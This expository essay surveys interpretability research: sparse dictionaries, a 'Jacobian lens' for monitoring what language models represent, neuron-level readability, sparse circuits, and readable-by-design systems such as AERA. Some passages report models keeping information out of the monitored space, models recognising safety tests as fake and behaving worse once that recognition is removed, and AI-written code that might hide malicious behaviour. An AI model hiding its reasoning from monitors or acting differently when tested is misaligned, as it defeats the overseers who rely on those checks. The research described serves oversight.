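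Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the dictionary has features for "cat" with the pattern (1, 0), "chair" with (0, 1) and "bread" with (0.6, 0.8). If the activity is (3, 4), it could consist of 3 units of cat and 4 of chair, or of 5 units of bread. Both rebuild it exactly, so only the penalty separates them. With λ at 0.1, the two losses are

0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

When an activation can be explained either by one feature, "bread", or by two, "cat" and "chair", training a sparse dictionary favours "bread" because that explanation uses fewer features. This is a sensible guess if only a few concepts are usually active at once. If the passage was about a cat on a chair, the dictionary is wrong, and the error does not show up in the loss. Researchers also have to strengthen or suppress a feature and check that the model's behaviour changes as expected from the feature's name.

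Dictionaries soon grew very large. Ball mentions tens of millions of features in models such as Claude and GPT-4, but thinks these cover only a small fraction of what the models have learned. He quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic, who suggested that most features might be too rare to find. Even the features researchers have found belong to the dictionary, which only approximates the original network.

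Even with good features, a network would not be as readable as a computer program. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that many features have to share the same limited channel between layers, which creates connections between unrelated features. Some of these connections never affect the model's behaviour, like lines of a program that never run, and others make it slightly worse. Someone reading the weights could easily mistake either kind for a meaningful part of the design.

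### Following one computation

Researchers can use features to trace how a model reaches an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas became active and led the model to answer Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. They said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

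Anthropic published a cheaper method in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the "Jacobian lens", which estimates what a model's activity is preparing it to say, whether at once or later. At each position in a text, the model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Call this list h. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated

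J = average of ∂h(last layer) / ∂h(layer ℓ)

The derivative measures how much the numbers in the last layer change when those in layer ℓ change slightly. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 texts to find the effect a pattern usually has, rather than its effect in one passage. To read new activity, they multiplied the activity by this average, J, and applied the model's usual final step, which gave a ranking of words.

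One example is the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which Claude Opus 4.5 answers correctly without writing out any steps. The lens shows almost nothing meaningful in the first third of the layers. In later layers, the result of each step appears in the order a person would calculate it. The number 21 reaches the top of the ranking about 71 per cent of the way through, 42 replaces it about eight per cent further on, and 49 comes first only in the final layers.

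To check that a model uses such steps, the researchers changed them. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, the model was writing a line to rhyme with "night", and the lens showed "fight" before the model had started the line. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light".

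Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, so the model seems to have used the concept before working out the answer. This suggests that the swap didn't work merely because the pattern for "spider" contained a little of the pattern for "8".

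The lens captures a small part of the model's activity, which the researchers call the J-space. The J-space holds about 25 concepts at a time and accounts for no more than 10 per cent of the variation in activity at any layer. But in one set of two-step questions, changing only the part of a concept inside the J-space redirected 61 per cent of the answers, while changing the much larger part outside it redirected 28 per cent. The latter figure fell to 6 per cent when the researchers also stopped changes made outside the J-space from spreading back into it.

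In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) reported an improved lens that finds intermediate steps more reliably. It sorts the network's activity into groups, calculates an average for each and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

### What a monitor could miss

A model can use information without putting it in the J-space. The Anthropic researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, so it evidently also represented the language in another way that the swap did not affect.

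A similar test used text with lines of a fixed width. The model broke its own lines at about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens throughout the passage. Both tasks depend on line length, but someone watching only the J-space would have seen the model track it only in the second.

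The researchers say that training might reinforce harmful behaviour until it becomes routine and no longer needs the J-space. They do not claim that monitoring the J-space would detect every dangerous plan. The lens can also miss ideas that have no single-word name, and some of its readings make no sense.

They also came close to testing Yudkowsky's 2001 worry that an AI might hide its thoughts. They told models to copy a sentence while either thinking about a subject or ignoring it. The subject appeared in the J-space much less often when the instruction was to ignore it, but still more often than when nobody had mentioned it. So these models have some control over what appears there, but not enough to keep a thought out reliably. That is reassuring about the models they tested, though a more capable model might have better control.

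The lens has already revealed things that a test of behaviour would miss. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space, a sign that the model had recognised the situation as a test. Removing these concepts sometimes led to harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. In those cases, the model had passed for a reason that might not apply outside the test, like the network in the tank story.

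### The case for reading single neurons

In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped popularise superposition, said in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the evidence for it had been misread. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went back to the image networks that had seemed confusing. In one famous network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer had been easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were. Cammarata concluded that the old architecture had caused much of the mess and that poor tools had made it look worse.

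Cammarata also looked at Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, so Cammarata counted each direction separately. Roughly 90 per cent of these directions had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

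The 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who knows this history sees one job that has grown, while someone who sees only the examples might count two. Cammarata makes this point and warns against taking the number too precisely.

Anthropic's work supports part of this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in an open Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, but its output is "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

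They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, as connectionists had long said. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, so a fact can be spread out and still be readable.

Arora, Wu and colleagues had reached a compatible result in January 2026, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They could describe a computation with about as few neurons as dictionary features, and about 100 neurons were enough to control how a model handled one point of grammar. If this holds widely, researchers can study the network itself instead of a dictionary that imitates it.

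inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, argues that the amount of reading still grows with the model. The post reports tests on 23 open models to find how many neurons each must keep active for a word fragment if its prediction error is to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each one has a clear job, nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to explain one word. The post does not test the claim that 90 per cent have one main job.

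### Whether explanations predict new cases

A description of a neuron may fit the examples that someone used to write it and fail on the next one. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested for this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another open model. AI agents wrote the descriptions, and the researchers then used them in three ways:

- **Detection.** A second model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
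- **Simulation.** The researchers switched the neuron off and replaced its strongest activity with what the description predicted. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
- **Writing new examples.** Agents used descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion word fragments.

The last test is the most impressive, because a description that only summarised old examples would be unlikely to beat all of them. The detection score is less impressive than it looks. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time both when it fires and when it does not. The share of the judge's positive answers that are correct is

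(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019

So 98 per cent of its alarms would be false. Random text is also an easy comparison, since a description such as "mentions of Colorado" rules out nearly all of it.

Predicting how a neuron responds is also far from enough to predict what the whole model will do. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire work but points out that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The descriptions are based on how neurons respond to text that researchers have collected. That text may not cover the situations that produce new behaviour, just as the photographs in the tank story included no tanks on sunny days.

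*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had hidden in models by further training. The second test is closer to what safety requires, because the hidden behaviour did not show up in the models' ordinary answers.

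### What the designed mind was supposed to offer

The programmers of a seed AI would have had some information that no method yet supplies for a network. In the example of the triangular light bulb, they could have seen that "triangular" modified "light bulb" and not the other way round. The Jacobian lens gives a list of concepts, such as "spider, legs, eight", but doesn't show how they are related. This is a serious loss for many sentences, because "the user deceives the model" and "the model deceives the user" contain the same concepts.

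Removing a concept would also have been easier in a seed AI than in a language model, where developers who try to remove dangerous knowledge often cannot tell whether it has gone. Shone and Dunlap examined several methods of "unlearning" and found that most seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Examining the neurons helped to reveal this, so interpretability can help developers detect failed unlearning even when it cannot give them a method that works.

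But nobody ever built the designed mind, so its promised visibility was never tested and cannot be compared with the results for trained networks, where 70 per cent of the swaps succeeded and a quarter of the prompts gave a satisfying insight. The mind would also have become harder to read as it rewrote itself. In 2001 Yudkowsky told designers to plan for rapid changes made without human help. After enough of these changes, the AI would have written most of its code. The programmers would then need either interpretability methods or explanations written by the AI, and they could trust those explanations only if they already had good reason to trust the AI.

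## Systems built to be readable from the start

Yudkowsky's institute never built the readable mind it planned, but others have tried to build AI whose structure they could understand. The attempt closest to a seed AI came from Iceland.

### AERA and constructivist AI

The AI researcher Kristinn Thórisson spent almost two decades on what he calls constructionist systems, including software for Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023) quotes him describing their overall architecture as "mostly designed from the top-down and programmed by hand." In a 2014 MIRI interview, *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*, he said he abandoned this approach because he had found no way to give a hand-built system the ability to extend its own program, which a machine needs if it has to handle tasks its designers never foresaw.

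He also thought that large hand-written systems were bound to contain mistakes, many of which appear only when a particular internal state coincides with a particular outside situation. If a program has 20 yes-or-no settings and its surroundings have 20 yes-or-no conditions, there are 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) combinations, more than anyone can test.

Thórisson's alternative is constructivist AI, in which people write a small seed and the system builds the rest from experience. "What we do is therefore seed AI," he told the interviewer. He classed every other approach, including neural networks, as constructionist. Yudkowsky's plan is partly constructionist by this standard, because programmers would have had to write a lot of machinery before the AI could take over.

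Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the system they built, AERA. Its knowledge consists of many small rules, each linking one pattern of events to another that follows it. AERA uses a rule forwards to predict and backwards to plan. Take a rule about a moving hand:

new position = old position + speed × time

If the hand is at 10 centimetres and moving at 5 centimetres a second, AERA predicts that it will be at 20 centimetres in two seconds. If the goal is for the hand to be at 30 centimetres by then, AERA works backwards and sets a sub-goal of moving it at (30 − 10) / 2 = 10 centimetres a second.

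AERA builds new rules when a prediction fails or a goal succeeds unexpectedly. It searches recent events and guesses that an earlier one caused a later one. Many of these guesses are wrong, so it keeps a score for each rule and deletes the ones that predict badly. It also records every use of a rule, with the input and the result, so a person can trace a decision back through the rules that produced it.

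In their first test, Nivel and colleagues had AERA watch two people in a simulated video call, where one asked the other to move blocks around a table. The seed contained a few commands, such as "grab" and "point at", some categories for what the system would see and hear, simple rules about what the commands do, and one or two goals. After about two and a half minutes, AERA could play either person's role without error. It had learned that "there" goes with a pointing gesture and that "it" means the object under discussion.

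The second test was an interview about recycling, with a vocabulary of 100 words. The researchers gave AERA no grammar. After watching for about 20 hours, it could ask or answer the questions in correctly ordered sentences, point at the right objects and take turns at the right moments. The researchers reported no mistakes in recordings that lasted tens of minutes.

This is impressive for so little data, since a language model needs vastly more text before it can produce a sensible sentence. But AERA had learned only one kind of interview on one subject, whereas a trained language model can talk about almost anything. AERA watched two of its own developers, and an ordinary speech recogniser, limited to the permitted words, turned their speech into text. The two tests don't show how AERA would cope with an open conversation.

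AERA also changed less of itself than a seed AI would. It learned new skills, but the program that ran its rules stayed fixed, and the designers prevented AERA from changing how it handled its basic goals. AERA could build rules about its own operation, although the researchers did not use that ability in the tests.

Its designers wrote no separate part for planning or learning, which they called "emergent processes" that result from running many small rules. But they had written the procedure that builds and scores the rules, and they knew why it should lead to learning, so this is less of a concession to Charpentier than it sounds.

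Thórisson contrasted AERA's explicit logic with "largely impenetrable" networks, and thought people would be able to inspect how it worked. Inspection is most helpful for explaining what AERA has already done. Nivel and colleagues expected it to respond differently when a situation recurred, because it would have revised its rules in the meantime. Someone could read exactly why it picked up a bottle and still be unsure what it would do the next time.

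### OpenCog and Hyperon

OpenCog, an open-source project that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel helped start in 2008, combines several hand-written methods. One draws logical conclusions, another evolves small programs, and a third selects what to work on next. They share one store of knowledge, a web of nodes and links with numbers that rate how likely each item is to be true and how much attention it should get. A person can look up any link and its numbers. Developers have used OpenCog to control characters in virtual worlds, but it did not become the general intelligence they wanted.

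Its successor, Hyperon, also uses a shared store but gives programs more freedom to rewrite it. *ActPC-Chem* (2024) proposes a possible core for Hyperon in which rules can rewrite other rules. For example, one rule might replace an overcomplicated part of the store with something shorter. The system would predict, measure its error and adjust the rules responsible, much as AERA does. In December 2024 this was still a proposal, so its performance cannot yet be compared with that of trained networks.

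In principle, Hyperon is closer to Yudkowsky's definition of a seed AI than AERA was, because the rules that make changes can themselves change. This could also make Hyperon harder to read, since someone who had understood the rules would have to keep checking which ones still applied.

### Plain code written by AI

Under a 2024 proposal called "constructability", developers would start with an ordinary program that people can read. When the program made a mistake, a language model would write a correction, and developers would add it only after people had approved it and automatic tests had checked it. Large jobs would go to many specialised programs instead of one general mind. Its supporters hope a language model could eventually help write its own replacement in plain code.

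Their favourite precedent is the chess program Stockfish. Before 2020 it improved by more than 700 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, while its code stayed about the same length. The expected score for a player with a 700-point advantage is

1 / (1 + 10^(−700/400)) ≈ 0.98

so the later version would take about 98 per cent of the points against the earlier one. Readable code can evidently improve a great deal without getting longer, although Stockfish has since gone over to a neural network for judging positions.

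The supporters also tried a small experiment in recognising flowers. A language model drew up a plan in which a flower head consists of petals around a disc, and the researchers trained a tiny network to recognise each part. On a set of pictures in which half showed the flowers, the combined system was right about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for an ordinary small network. Although the plan was readable, the petal detector was still a network that nobody had read.

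The proposal depends on whether people or AI systems can put what a network knows into code. Evidence from chess is somewhat encouraging, since researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. But the grandmasters already had a lifetime of skill to draw on, and a program would need that skill written out as well.

### Networks with most of their connections removed

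Researchers can also use training but restrict what it can produce. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Training determined which weights those were and what they did.

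OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a network in which each neuron is meant to have only a few dozen connections, instead of the thousands in an ordinary network. A neuron with fewer connections should be easier to follow. To measure the benefit, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance, separately for each of 20 simple tasks. The part that remained for each task, called a circuit, was about 16 times smaller than in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

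One task was to end a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has only 12 parts and nine connections:

1. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there.
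3. If the copied signal is positive, the model writes a double mark. If it is negative, it writes a single one.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, then compares the average with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, ten symbols that include two opening brackets give an average of 0.2, so the model uses two closing brackets, while ten symbols with only one opening bracket give 0.1, so it uses one.

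Anyone who understands this method can see how to fool it. If the list with two opening brackets grows to 20 symbols, the average falls to 0.1 and the model should wrongly close only one. A stray bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and cause the opposite mistake. Gao and colleagues found that both tricks worked. Lengthening the list also fooled ordinary networks of similar ability. These results are much better evidence of understanding than a neat diagram, because the researchers predicted failures they had not yet seen.

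A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao calls this a "terrible cost" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. The researchers also could not keep their models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A year later, in November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed both problems as unsolved.

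Making a model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights made it both more capable and easier to read. But Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to catch up with the best ordinary ones, and would rather use them to study ordinary models. In one experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary network, with a translation between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change across, the ordinary network became much more likely to write the other mark.

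Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Their model predicts text in children's stories, and only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at a time. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 neurons and used them to judge whether each neuron would fire on new examples. Its judgements were right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for an ordinary network that predicted the stories equally well and 50 per cent for guessing. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reproduce a prediction almost fully, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

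The sparse network needed eight times as many neurons in each layer to match the ordinary one. That penalty is far smaller than the one at OpenAI, but the two figures measure different things. A model of children's stories also has much less to learn than a model that writes software.

### Whether the small circuits are the real ones

A circuit can be small and easy to read and still misdescribe the network. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI work on short stories and found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then used the pruning procedure to look for a circuit that performs an absurd task. The circuit had to produce "is" after "when leo went to the woods" and "when" after the same sentence about Rita. The procedure found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. A sensible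 version of the task, producing "he" or "she", took about 10 parts.

The procedure had assembled the absurd rule by choosing which parts of the model to delete, much as someone can cut up a newspaper to spell out a message that no journalist wrote. The model had presumably never learned the rule.

Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". A model can get this right by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender, but the second method works only if the two people's genders differ. Drori pruned the model using only examples in which they did. The full model also got 81 per cent of the same-gender cases right, so it could not have been relying on the second method, but many of the pruned circuits used it and failed on those cases. In some circuits, a part that had responded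 to male names before pruning responded to female names afterwards.

Drori blames the pruning and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this problem by examining single weights in the full model. They removed a weight, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. If the rule is right, this should repair most of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else should repair very little. For one weight, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from", and it accounted for nearly all of the effect.

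| Network | Non-zero weights that passed on the text used to write the rule | Weights that passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, and the advantage grows under the stricter test. But 85 per cent of the non-zero weights in the best of these networks still failed that test. Some of them may have a simple function that the test's rules could not express, because the rules mostly concerned one word and its neighbours. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

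### What a label guarantees

A hand-built system comes with names for its parts, and much of its appeal depends on those names. In 2022 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that people trust them too much. His example is a standard diagram of cause and effect, in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery.

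The diagram is easy to read, but the calculation doesn't use its words. The same mathematics could model how well a person sleeps if "rain" and "sprinkler" were replaced with "room temperature" and "exercise". If the words were replaced with random strings, the diagram would be no clearer than a few neurons. For Wentworth, interpretability means finding out what in the world a part corresponds to. A programmer who labels a part "tree" has not shown that it responds to trees. With a neural network, people at least know that they don't know what the parts correspond to.

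Yudkowsky had used nearly the same argument about bare tokens to show that classical programs lacked understanding. Wentworth applied it to the people reading the program. One of AERA's goals, for example, was "pleasing the interviewer", which its designers had defined as the interviewer saying "thank you" or asking another question. A reader who trusted the label would expect the goal to depend on whether the interviewer was pleased, but an annoyed interviewer who said "thank you" would also have satisfied it.

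A later review of Wentworth's post accepted the argument but called the title too strong, because the number of parts matters. A system that solves a problem with five unlabelled parts is easier to understand than one that needs 5,000, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, nobody can understand either system.

Other readers objected that labels go wrong less badly in hand-written programs. A programmer's variable may drift from its intended meaning through a mistake, but someone chose that meaning and can restore it, whereas a learned part never had an intended meaning. The objection is fair for small programs but weaker for anything as capable as a language model. People could not write all of such a system by hand, so even a logical system would have to learn most of its parts from data.

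Learned parts can still get some meaning from labels that designers chose. AERA's designers connected words such as "hand" and "cube" to particular sensors, so a rule that AERA learned about hands and cubes was fairly easy to read from the start. A label also gives the reader a specific claim to test, though the reader still has to test it. The sparse networks had no labels, and a researcher needed roughly a day to explain each of three small circuits.

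### Following a million lines

Supporters of constructability estimate that a readable mind might take about 100 million lines of code, about as many as they attribute to Apple's macOS. They reason that someone who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years, without sleeping, would learn about 10 million, and they allow ten lines for each. The number of concepts is generous, but ten lines each may be too few if every concept needs as many links as Yudkowsky's butterfly concept.

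Suppose a careful reviewer can read 200 lines an hour and works 2,000 hours a year. A million lines would take

1,000,000 / 200 = 5,000 hours

or two and a half years. A hundred million would take 250 years, so 100 reviewers would need two and a half years, by which time a self-improving program would have changed. Reading each line is also the easy part. If the million lines form 10,000 functions of 100 lines each, there are almost 50 million pairs of functions that might affect each other.

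Programmers already maintain software of this size without anyone knowing all of it. They divide it into parts that communicate in a few agreed ways, and they test it heavily. The database program SQLite has about 590 lines of tests for every line of the program. These methods handle honest mistakes well enough, but an AI that wrote the code might have hidden something in it. Programmers have held contests to write C programs that look innocent but do something malicious, and the best entries look like ordinary code with, at worst, a small mistake. If reviewers cannot trust the author, they have to treat every bug as possibly deliberate.

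Size is a problem for sparse networks too. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and parts that the researchers left out of their explanation add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues thought someone who did not already know what task to look for might be able to trace the first circuit, but would find the second difficult. For complex behaviour in a more capable model, they expected circuits so large that people might need AI to read them. They also acknowledged that some abilities might have no simple description.

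They suggest training a sparse model on a narrow but important subject, such as deception, and reading only that model. Engineers do something similar when they investigate a fault in a large program and follow only the code that ran. So even when a system grows large, people can still read enough of it to learn why it did a particular thing. To show that it will never deceive anyone, they would also have to understand the code that has not run yet.
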